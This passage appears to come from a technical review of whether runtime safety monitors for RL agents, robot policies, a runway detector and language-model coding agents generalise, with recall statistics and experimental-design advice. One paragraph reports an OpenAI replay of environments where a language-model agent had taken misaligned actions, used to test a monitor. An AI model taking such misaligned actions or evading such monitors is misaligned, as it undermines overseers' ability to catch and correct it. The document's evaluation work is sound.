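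Collecting new labels as the agent changes would help, but it takes longer as catastrophes become rarer. In Pong, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples, at 0.8 seconds of labelling per frame, took about four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days.

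A blocker that learns from fewer examples would need less human oversight. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) compares two kinds of blocker, each trained on between 500 and 2,000 steps of human oversight. The model-based blocker was on average 20% more accurate than the model-free one at predicting the person's decisions on held-out data, and it missed no dangerous action at three of the four training sizes. That test measures agreement with a person on recorded actions, so a blocker could pass it and still fail as the first Road Runner blocker did. To detect such a failure, evaluators have to keep measuring the blocker's misses for as long as the agent learns. In Road Runner, a test that ended after 10 million frames would have missed the rise in deaths.

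## Does a monitor carry over to other environments and domains?

Engineers may also want to use a monitor in conditions its developers never tested, such as on a different road, for another robot task or outside the simulator. The claim that a monitor generalises to new conditions can mean three things:

- *Method transfer*: engineers can collect new data, train a new monitor by the same method and get similar results.
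- *Monitor transfer*: a monitor that is already trained still ranks unsafe episodes above safe ones.
- *Threshold transfer*: the trained monitor's alarm threshold keeps its recall and false-positive rate.

A monitor may separate safe from unsafe episodes equally well in a new environment but have different error rates at the same threshold. Suppose a driving agent's monitor gives scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe episodes and on 2 for unsafe ones. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 64%. If every score rises by 1 when the agent moves to a busier road, the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the scores keep the same order, but the false-positive rate rises to 26% and recall to 91%.

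The SMARLA study tests only whether the method transfers, not whether a trained monitor does, because Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a new random forest in each environment. They could not have reused a forest from another environment, because the abstract states differ. Cart-Pole, for example, has two actions and Mountain-Car has three, so the abstract states of one don't exist in the other. The method also worked less well in some environments, with the highway monitor performing much worse than the other two.

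### Three tasks on a real robot

Liu and colleagues tested method transfer for their monitor ReAP on a two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. The researchers also trained a separate monitor for each task, using 200 runs for the cloth, 42 for the plates and 40 for the cubes, and tested each one on another 40 runs.

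They compared ReAP with six other monitors, including FIPER and the monitor from *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025). Alarms had no effect on the robot, so all seven monitors judged the same runs. The table gives each monitor's *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 0.5.

| Monitor and what it uses | Cloth | Plates | Cubes |
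|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP: current images and the predicted result of the next actions | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| SAFE: the policy's internal activations | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| RND: unfamiliarity | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| LogpZO: unfamiliarity, measured differently | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| ACCEL: uncertainty while generating an action | 0.639 | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| STAC: inconsistency among sampled actions | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |
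| FIPER: unfamiliarity together with uncertain actions | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |

FIPER ranks joint first on cubes, fourth on plates and last on cloth. An engineer who chose it for its results on cubes and then used it for cloth folding would have a monitor barely better than one that never raises an alarm.

With only 40 runs per task, small differences could be due to chance. If half the runs failed, classifying one run differently would change a monitor's balanced accuracy by 0.025 at a given threshold, so the results on the plates task are too close to rank ReAP, LogpZO and SAFE. FIPER's rise from 0.513 to 0.800 is nearly three standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

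The ranking also depends on the measure and on how Liu and colleagues trained the competing monitors. On cloth, SAFE beats ReAP when the measure also rewards early alarms (0.624 to 0.603). SAFE's original training target marks every step of a failed run as a failure, but Liu and colleagues used a target that rises gradually from 0 to 1. In one simulated setting, the gradual target made SAFE's alarms earlier but lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.797, above ReAP's 0.770, to 0.687.

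### Tasks the monitor has never seen

Gu and colleagues designed SAFE to work on new tasks without retraining, because a robot that follows written instructions may receive a new task at any time and nobody can collect failures for every possible task in advance. SAFE learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks. In its simpler version, a small neural network converts the policy's activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total of these numbers.

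Gu and colleagues tested monitor transfer on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long, simulated manipulation tasks. They trained SAFE on seven tasks, held out the other three, and averaged the results over three such splits. They did this for three vision-language-action policies and tested a fourth in another simulator, SimplerEnv. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the monitor measures | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
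|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to recorded activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliarity (LogpZO) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Distance from recorded activations, scaled by their spread | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Five of these six monitors score between 0.80 and 0.82 on new runs of the training tasks, so a study limited to those tasks would not have shown how differently they transfer. The distance measure falls furthest, dropping from 0.88 to 0.53 in SimplerEnv, probably because a new task produces unfamiliar activations even when the agent succeeds. The score for the spread among sampled actions hardly changes, since that method learns nothing from particular tasks.

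The held-out tasks were new to the monitor but probably not to the policies. On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues used released policies that their developers had already fine-tuned on the benchmark. A policy may produce different activations and fail in different ways on a task that is also new to it, so this test doesn't show how SAFE would perform on such tasks. However, the researchers tuned SAFE's settings on the same runs that supply the figures for the training tasks, so those figures may be slightly too high and the true drop slightly smaller.

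The AUROCs don't measure how well a threshold transfers, because they don't depend on the threshold. Gu and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, using the scores of successful runs kept out of training. If a designer accepts false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the method finds a time-varying threshold that at most about 10% of new successful runs should cross. This guarantee requires the new runs to be *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined runs is equally likely. Runs of a new task don't meet that condition, so their false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower.

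Liu and colleagues also held out three of the ten LIBERO tasks, but they reset the thresholds using successful runs of the new tasks, so their test measures how well a monitor transfers when it is given a new threshold. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.770 when trained on all ten tasks. FIPER's was 0.600, compared with 0.808. ReAP still had the highest average, but its lead over the next monitor (0.661) was much smaller than the variation between repetitions.

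In a further test, Liu and colleagues kept the tasks and thresholds fixed and changed the agent. ReAP reached 0.818 on the new policy in one direction and 0.676 in the other, compared with 0.865 and 0.770 for monitors trained on the same policy they monitored.

### Released monitors on new coding runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran two publicly released monitors on language-model agents' coding runs in SWE-rebench. One of them, Dubey's monitor, learns from a single class of runs, and its pooled AUROC stayed close to chance through the first thirty steps.

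A low score on new data can mean either that the monitor failed to transfer or that the new runs contain little to detect. Comparing the monitor with a predictor trained on the new data helps distinguish the two. The study's predictors, trained on SWE-rebench, were at chance within tasks, so individual runs may have contained little early warning for any monitor to find. But the same predictors were clearly above chance in the pooled comparison, so Dubey's monitor largely missed the information about which tasks were hard.

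EarlyEval, the other released monitor, appears to have transferred much better only by its pooled score. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was 0.72 before the agent had done anything and 0.77 by the end of the runs. Its within-task AUROC was 0.500 before the start and still below 0.58 at the end. EarlyEval could therefore help choose which tasks to attempt, but it gave little basis for stopping a particular run.

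These results are hard to assign to one kind of transfer because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues don't state plainly whether they refitted EarlyEval or Dubey's monitor. They divided SWE-rebench into five parts and ran EarlyEval's released features on them, which suggests that they refitted its classifier. They describe Dubey's result as weak "transfer", which suggests that they used that monitor as released. A study that reruns someone else's monitor could report results for both the original and a refitted version. If the refitted monitor did well and the original did badly, the method would have transferred but the trained monitor would not.

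### A runway detector in fog and noise

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, kept monitors and thresholds fixed while image quality changed. They monitored a perception model rather than an agent. The model is a neural network that finds the runway in an image taken from a landing aircraft, and its output does not affect the next image.

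Their out-of-distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied it is) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Another monitor rejects an image if the network's activations differ from those that accompanied correct detections in training. The normal test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from training. The researchers then repeated it with five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths.

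Availability cost here is the share of all images that a monitor rejected although the network was right. On normal images, it was already 0.150 for the out-of-distribution monitor, compared with 0.066 for the activation monitor, though their safety gains were almost the same (0.041 and 0.040). Under corruption, the out-of-distribution monitor's availability cost rose in 13 of the 15 conditions, to as much as 0.679.

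The availability cost can fall simply because the network gets fewer images right. The table therefore gives the share of wrong detections and the share of right detections that each monitor rejected, calculated from the published figures.

| Images | Network wrong | Out-of-distribution monitor rejects: wrong / right | Activation monitor rejects: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
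| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejects correct and incorrect detections at nearly the same rate in every row. It responds to the corruption, but its rejections barely depend on whether the network still detects objects correctly. Under heavy noise it prevents every error by rejecting every image. The activation monitor is better on normal images, but under heavy noise it rejects correct detections far more often than incorrect ones, so both the monitor and its threshold fail to transfer.

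Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are relatively rare in practice. That argument depends on where the aircraft flies, and it doesn't cover the false alarms on normal images. The paper gives a 1% cut-off as an example of how to set the limits. If the researchers used that value at both ends of all four measurements, the monitor would have rejected at most 8% of its training images. It rejected 19% of the normal test images, and the monitors' combined results imply a rate of about 18% even among images taken within the permitted approach path. New runways alone may therefore have more than doubled the rejection rate.

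### From simulator to deployment

In the landing study, Dario and colleagues left out the real footage in their source dataset because they had trained the network only on synthetic images, so their results do not cover real cameras. Moving a monitor from the simulator where it was developed to a real machine changes the sensors, the frequency of violations and the kinds of violation that can occur.

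A small change in a sensor can make an alarm threshold unsuitable. The detector of unusual speeds described earlier has a mean of 25 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2. With an alarm threshold of 9, it flags speeds more than three standard deviations from the mean, or 0.27% of normal readings if they follow a normal distribution. If a real speedometer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the readings rises to 2.8 and the detector flags 3.4% of them, about twelve times as many, even though the car drives exactly as before. Noisy readings can also affect a monitor that takes its input from the agent, as SMARLA does, because they change the Q-values.

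Engineers can correct such a false-alarm rate fairly easily because safe drives are plentiful. With 500 safe drives, they can estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 2 percentage points and then adjust the threshold. Recall is much harder to check. Estimating a recall of about 70% to within 10 points takes roughly 80 violations, which means 800,000 drives if the car crashes once in 10,000. The alarms would also have to stay disconnected from the brakes during those drives, since braking would change the outcomes. Engineers may therefore know the false-alarm rate in deployment but have only the simulator's figure for recall.

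New kinds of violation add to the uncertainty about recall. A driving simulator that doesn't model ice produces no skids on ice, so a classifier trained there has no examples of them. An out-of-distribution detector doesn't need examples, but it can catch a skid only if its inputs look unusual early enough for the car to respond.

One way to test a monitor on failures from real use is to replay them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test of a monitor that reviews a language-model agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately. OpenAI reran a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, this time with the new safeguards active. According to the company, the safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and those they missed were all of low severity.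 The model didn't necessarily attempt the same misaligned actions in the replays, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect.

OpenAI reports no counts or false-alarm rate for this test. It tested the new safeguards together, so the monitor's own contribution is unknown. The test also used environments with known failures, so it provides evidence about similar failures but not about transfer to new ones.

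### One stated operating domain

A monitor may not need to work outside its system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The landing network's domain is a single, fully visible runway with distinctive markings, in clear daylight, with the aircraft no more than 3 nautical miles away and within set limits on its position and angle. An airline that uses the network only in these conditions does not need its monitor to work on a warehouse robot as well.

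A narrower claim is easier to support. Evaluators can list the conditions in the domain, sample test runs from all of them and set the threshold on runs like those the monitor will watch. The guarantee from conformal prediction then becomes much more plausible. On this view, SMARLA's Cart-Pole test already supports the useful claim that the monitor catches at least about 95% of violations by that trained agent when it starts from states like those tested. Nobody has to show that the same method works on a highway before relying on it for the cart. The highway result is weak even for a narrowly defined domain, because the monitor missed a third of the collisions there.

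This argument works only if the test data match the stated domain and somebody can tell when the system leaves it. Dario and colleagues found that 36% of the images in their original training set lay outside the approach path, and removed them before training. For flights, they built a third monitor that checks the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits. Such rules are easier to verify than a neural network, but this monitor had no information about the weather, so it raised no alarm for fog, which was outside the stated domain.

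A system can also leave the domain without being in danger. The position monitor rejected about 20% of the normal test images, but the network had found the runway correctly in more than three quarters of those. A designer can widen the domain to accept some of these images, but then has to test the system and its other monitors in the added conditions. For a learning agent, the domain should also specify the agent's version, because retraining can change which situations are dangerous. The landing system lacks a weather check, but an airline could use the airport's visibility report instead and switch the network off whenever the report mentions fog.

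## How can a study show that its result generalises?

An airline that uses its runway detector only in clear daylight needs evidence only for those conditions. Many monitor studies, however, present a method for reinforcement learning agents in general after testing it on a few agents in a few environments. The amount of evidence needed for this wider claim depends on how much results vary between agents and between environments, and three results provide very little information about that variation.

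### What three environments allow

SMARLA caught all 99 violations in Cart-Pole. If its true recall were 97%, it would catch 99 in a row with probability 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A lower recall would make the result even less likely, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall is about 97%. In Mountain-Car it caught all 132 violations, which gives a lower bound of 98%. On the highway it caught 40 of 59, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 55% to 78%.

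Running more episodes would tighten these bounds. Showing a recall above 99% would require the monitor to catch 299 violations in a row, which would take about 3,000 Cart-Pole episodes. But the bounds apply only to further episodes of the same trained agent from similar starting states, so more Cart-Pole episodes would not show how well the monitor works in a fourth environment.

A rough prediction for a fourth environment has to come from the spread of the first three results. The recalls of 100%, 100% and 68% have a mean of 89 and a standard deviation $s$ of 18.6 percentage points. If recalls across environments follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for one more environment is

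$$\bar R\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}=89\pm 4.30\times 18.6\times\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{3}}\approx 89\pm 92$$

where $n$ is 3 and $t$ is the value from Student's distribution with two degrees of freedom. The interval runs from −3% to 182%, so it excludes no possible recall.

The formula rests on two crude assumptions. It assumes that recall is normally distributed, which can't be true because recall can't exceed 100% and two of the three results are already at that limit. It also treats the three environments as a random sample from the population that the fourth belongs to, but Zolfagharian and colleagues picked them because they are well known.

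A more sensible answer comes from the weaker assumption that the three tested environments and a new one are exchangeable, so that each is equally likely to have the lowest recall. The new environment then has at most a one in four chance of having a lower recall than all three tested ones. The lowest recall among those three was 68%, so the study supports a recall of at least 68% in a new environment with 75% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence would require testing 19 environments, and the bound would be the lowest recall among them.

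### How large the studies are

The table gives the sizes of six evaluations. The last one concerns language-model agents, and the one using a pedestrian scene tests a monitor of a car's object detector.

| Study | Environments | Agents | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 290 violations in 3,000 episodes |
| Mittag and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 180 runs with an injected fault |
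| Nasvytis and colleagues, correlated noise | 3 | One per environment and noise level | Noise changes partway through each run |
| Guerin and colleagues, pedestrian scene | 1 | 1 | About 8 accidents in 53 drives |
| Liu and colleagues, real robot | 3 tasks | 3 | 120 runs |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | 3 collections of tasks | 3, 1 and 17 models | About 106,000 failures in 154,000 runs |

Some studies cover more environments, though still far fewer than 19. Nasvytis and colleagues describe a benchmark by Danesh and Fern (2021) with seven classic environments, and another by Haider and colleagues (2023), who altered four environments to test their detector, PEDM.

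Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues have several hundred times as many failures as Zolfagharian and colleagues, but their evidence about other kinds of work is not proportionally stronger. Two of the three collections consist of coding tasks, and one of those comes from a single model. The third collection is by far the smallest, but it provides the best evidence on how results vary between agents because it includes 17 models.

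### The defence that everyone uses these benchmarks

Zolfagharian and colleagues defend their three case studies as widely used. Familiar benchmarks help readers, who know how a competent agent behaves in Cart-Pole and can spot a badly trained one. But wide use supports generalisation only if results on popular benchmarks also predict results elsewhere.

The results of Nasvytis and colleagues allow a small test of that, because Cart-Pole, Acrobot and Reacher are all standard environments. The agent's observations had light noise, and partway through each episode, each error began to depend on the one before it. In Cart-Pole, the detector DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.81 and PEDM had 0.55. DEXTER also scored higher in Acrobot, 0.74 to 0.57, but PEDM scored higher in Reacher, 0.81 to 0.67. A third method, borrowed from statistics, detects changes in the average of a data stream. Under strong noise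 of the same kind, its AUROC was 0.86 in Acrobot but only 0.53 in Reacher.

So a researcher who had tested DEXTER and PEDM only in Cart-Pole and Acrobot would have recommended the wrong one for the robot arm. But each of these numbers comes from a single trained agent, so the reversal in ranking may be due to either the environment or the particular agent.

Wide use of a benchmark can also limit how far results generalise. A hundred studies that test on Cart-Pole still cover only one environment. Methods that do badly there may never be published, and designers of later methods learn from the ones that did well, so the field as a whole can overfit to Cart-Pole even if every individual study is sound.

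### Counting agents instead of episodes

The uncertainty in a monitor's measured recall depends on how many independent observations the study has. Suppose a monitor watches ten agents, each of which commits 20 violations. It catches all 20 for eight of the agents, but only 5 of 20 for each of the other two, so its overall recall is 170/200, or 85%. Treating the 200 violations as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 89%.

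That interval is far too narrow for anyone who wants to use the monitor on an eleventh agent. The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. Here an evaluator should resample whole agents, keeping all of each agent's episodes. Some samples will contain neither of the two bad agents and others will contain several copies of them, so the interval is wide, from 62.5% to 100%.

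Mittag and colleagues resample whole episodes, which avoids the worse mistake of treating neighbouring steps as independent. However, they use only one policy, so their intervals cover variation between that policy's landings but not variation between policies.

Reinforcement learning researchers have a similar problem when they compare training algorithms, because the same algorithm can produce a good agent from one random seed and a poor one from another. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the probability of a wrong conclusion, and warns that the usual tests can misstate that probability when their assumptions fail. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) still describes the evidence from common practice as weak. It notes that computing power has become much cheaper, but experiments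 have grown just as quickly, and their scale often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) offers a widely known remedy, the *stratified bootstrap*. This method computes a confidence interval by resampling training runs separately within each task. Each run produces one agent, so runs are the right unit to resample for claims about retraining. The tasks stay fixed, however, so the interval does not account for variation across new tasks. The paper also warns that the intervals are too narrow with only three runs per task. The method is still in use, and *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports stratified bootstrap intervals together with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the results.

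The interquartile mean suits a comparison of algorithms, where one unlucky seed shouldn't decide the outcome. It is a poor summary for a safety monitor because it can hide the failures that a study most needs to report. In the example with ten agents, it is 100% because it discards the two agents whose violations the monitor mostly missed. A monitor study should report the ordinary mean and the result for the worst agent.

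### Where the variation comes from

Resampling gives an interval but doesn't show what would make it narrower. For that, an evaluator can split the variance of recall into parts that come from the environment, the agent and the individual violation. If an environment shifts recall by a typical amount $\sigma_E$, an agent within an environment by $\sigma_A$, and a single violation by $\sigma_V$, the standard error of average recall in a balanced study is

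$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_E}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{n_V}}$$

where $n_E$, $n_A$ and $n_V$ are the total numbers of environments, agents and violations.

The variance of SMARLA's recall across its three case studies is 346 squared percentage points. The highway recall, based on 59 violations, has a sampling variance of about 37, and the two perfect recalls have none by the usual formula, so chance in which violations were sampled explains an average of 12, or about 4%. The other 96%, roughly, comes from differences between the case studies. Each environment had only one agent, so the results cannot show how much of that is due to the environment and how much to the agent.

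The next table shows what different designs would achieve if $\sigma_E$ were 15 points and $\sigma_A$ 8 points (both illustrative), and $\sigma_V$ were 30 points (the value for a recall of 90%).

| Environments | Agents | Violations | Standard error of average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 290 | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2,900 | 9.8 points |
| 5 | 20 | 400 | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.8 points |
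| 20 | 40 | 800 | 3.7 points |

Under these assumptions, adding environments helps most. Going from 20 agents to 100 in the same five environments helps only a little, and collecting ten times as many violations from the same three agents would barely help. If agents differed more than environments did, the advice would change, so it is worth estimating the variation from each source in a small pilot before allocating computing time.

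### A crossed design

A study has to vary environment, algorithm and seed to separate their effects. A *crossed* design trains agents with every algorithm in every environment. With 5 environments, 4 algorithms and 5 seeds for each combination, the study would train 100 agents. SMARLA requires Q-values, so the four algorithms would have to come from the DQN family, such as plain DQN, Double DQN, dueling DQN and the NoisyNet version that Mittag and colleagues used. The results would then support claims about that family only. A study could also test a monitor that reads states and actions, rather than Q-values, on agents that learn a policy directly.

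If a study has 100 agents and each commits about 20 violations in its test episodes, the study has about 2,000 violations in total. The evaluator then trains the monitor repeatedly, each time leaving out a different part of the data and testing the monitor on that part.

| Left out | Rounds of training | Agents in each test | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed per combination | 5 | 20 | The monitor still works after engineers retrain the agent |
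| One algorithm | 4 | 25 | It works on agents from another algorithm |
| One environment | 5 | 20 | It works in an environment it has never seen |

Each round should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of bucket width and threshold, without using the part left out. A monitor may pass every test in the table and still fail when the algorithm and the environment are both new. To check for this, the evaluator can leave out one algorithm and one environment together, train on the 60 agents that involve neither, and test on the 5 that involve both. There are 20 such pairs to leave out.

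A SMARLA monitor trained in one environment can't be tested directly in another, because its abstract states don't exist there. A study could still test the method by developing it in four environments, writing down every rule for choosing settings, and then applying those rules unchanged in a fifth.

A crossed design still needs the earlier controls. If unsafe runs are shorter in all five environments, a monitor that only counts steps will transfer very well, and replication will make this uncontrolled artefact look more convincing. Every combination therefore needs a run-blind baseline, as well as the matched-time and null comparisons where they apply.

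Recall is also hard to estimate for agents that rarely fail. In 200 episodes, an agent that fails 10% of the time produces about 20 violations, and one that fails 1% of the time produces about two. Dropping the safer agents would limit the result to agents that fail often. A multilevel logistic regression can include them and give their few violations appropriate weight. It estimates average recall together with the variation between environments and agents.

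Even this study could not predict a monitor's recall in a sixth environment with much precision. With the figures assumed above, the 95% prediction interval for average recall there would extend about 46 percentage points either side of the estimate. That is half the width of the interval from SMARLA's three results, but still too wide to rely on. Five environments are enough to find out that a monitor doesn't generalise, but showing that it does would take many more, or a narrower set of similar ones.

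An engineer with only one environment and one algorithm needs less evidence to make a useful claim. Suppose the monitor must reach 90% recall, and the engineer retrains the agent from 59 new seeds. If the monitor does so for all 59 agents, the engineer can be 95% confident that it will do so for at least 95% of future retrainings (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The engineer must observe enough violations from each agent to establish that the monitor reaches 90% recall, which may take the most effort.

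### What it would cost

Zolfagharian and colleagues stopped at three environments partly because their experiments took four weeks of computing. If each agent in the crossed design took a third of that time, 100 agents would take more than two and a half years on the same computer.

But most of that time would not be needed again. The four weeks cover all the paper's research questions, including the comparison of many bucket widths, and the paper doesn't report how long each part took. The Farama Foundation's highway tutorial trains for 20,000 steps in about 25 minutes on a laptop. At that speed, training an agent for 70,000 steps and recording another 10,000 for the test takes 100 minutes, so 100 agents take about a week. Recording SMARLA's full 5,000 episodes from each agent, to fit a separate monitor to each, would raise the total to about 19 days.

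These estimates are for a simplified highway and leave out the tuning of the monitor. Harder environments need far more resources. Training a simulated humanoid for hundreds of thousands of episodes would take longer than a weekend, and a design with 100 agents and 40 runs each would require 4,000 supervised runs on a real robot. The objection that such studies take too many resources is valid in these settings.

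For simulators, a smaller design is enough to answer much of the question. Training one agent for each combination of the 5 environments and 4 algorithms takes 20 agents and gives a standard error of 7.1 points, compared with 6.8 for all 100 (see the table above). Training four extra seeds in one of the combinations gives a rough idea of how much seeds matter and brings the total to 24 agents, or about 40 hours at the tutorial's speed. This design can't show whether seeds matter more in some environments than in others, but it would have eight times as many agents as the SMARLA study.

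### Cheaper checks on a single agent

One useful test that needs no new agents is a *severity sweep*, which repeats the same fault at several strengths. Mittag and colleagues ran one on the fault that makes the simulated spacecraft move too far at every step, with PEDM as the detector and 20 runs at each strength. The last column gives the share of normal steps that PEDM flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps.

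| Movement per step, relative to normal | AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 17% |

The benchmark's main results use the strongest of these faults. A craft that moves more than twice as far as it should is easy to detect, but one that moves 15% too far is not, and a worn part may behave more like the weaker fault. The sweep addresses external validity only for the strength of a known fault. If the evaluator also records how often the craft crashes at each strength, the sweep addresses construct validity too, because a detector has little need to notice a fault that the agent can handle.

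A *targeted search* addresses the shortage of violations, which is a threat to statistical conclusion validity. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* illustrates the shortage with a car company that thinks the harm of one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. Random testing would take at least 100 million miles to show that the car is safe enough. In the paper's simulations, finding one fall of the humanoid took 77 hours with random starts. With a learned predictor that chose risky starts, it took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing also failed to rank 50 saved versions of the agent, because 36 of them never fell during the evaluation.

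Uesato and colleagues searched for failures of the agent, but an evaluator of monitors needs to find failures that the monitor misses, which are rarer. If the humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes and a monitor catches 97% of the falls, a miss occurs about once in 3.7 million episodes. The predictor found a fall every 33 episodes, so it might find a miss about every 1,100 episodes if the monitor also misses 3% of the falls found by the search.

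Searching changes the mixture of violations, so the evaluator has to correct for it when estimating recall. If ordinary use produces starting state $x_i$ with probability $p(x_i)$ and the search picks it with probability $q(x_i)$, then

$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,v_i\,a_i}{\sum_i w_i\,v_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in a violation, and $a_i$ is 1 if the alarm came first. The estimate is unreliable if the search almost never picks some dangerous starts, because a single violation from such a start would carry a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search and using the estimate from the random tests whenever those tests find several failures, so that the search at most doubles the amount of testing.

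Finally, evaluators can avoid leakage from the test episodes by fixing the alarm threshold before the test. Nasvytis and colleagues did this for a version of DEXTER that adds up how far each score exceeds the normal average. They found the highest total in each held-out normal episode and set the threshold so that only 1% of those episodes exceeded it.

The printed procedure will raise more false alarms than intended, though, because the running total can fall below zero while the threshold is being set but not in live use. The live total is therefore always at least as high as the one used to set the threshold. If the total behaves like a random walk, about 2% of normal episodes will raise a false alarm, twice the target. The researchers' code may differ from the printed version. Anyone who repeats the procedure can avoid the problem by calculating the total the same way when setting the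 threshold as in live use.

Researchers should fix the success criterion in advance, as well as the threshold. With 100 agents, a researcher could report the mean recall, the median, the recall in the best environment or the share of agents with recall above some level, and one of these will usually look good. Writing down a criterion such as "recall of at least 80% for at least 90 of the 100 agents" before the first test episode removes that choice.
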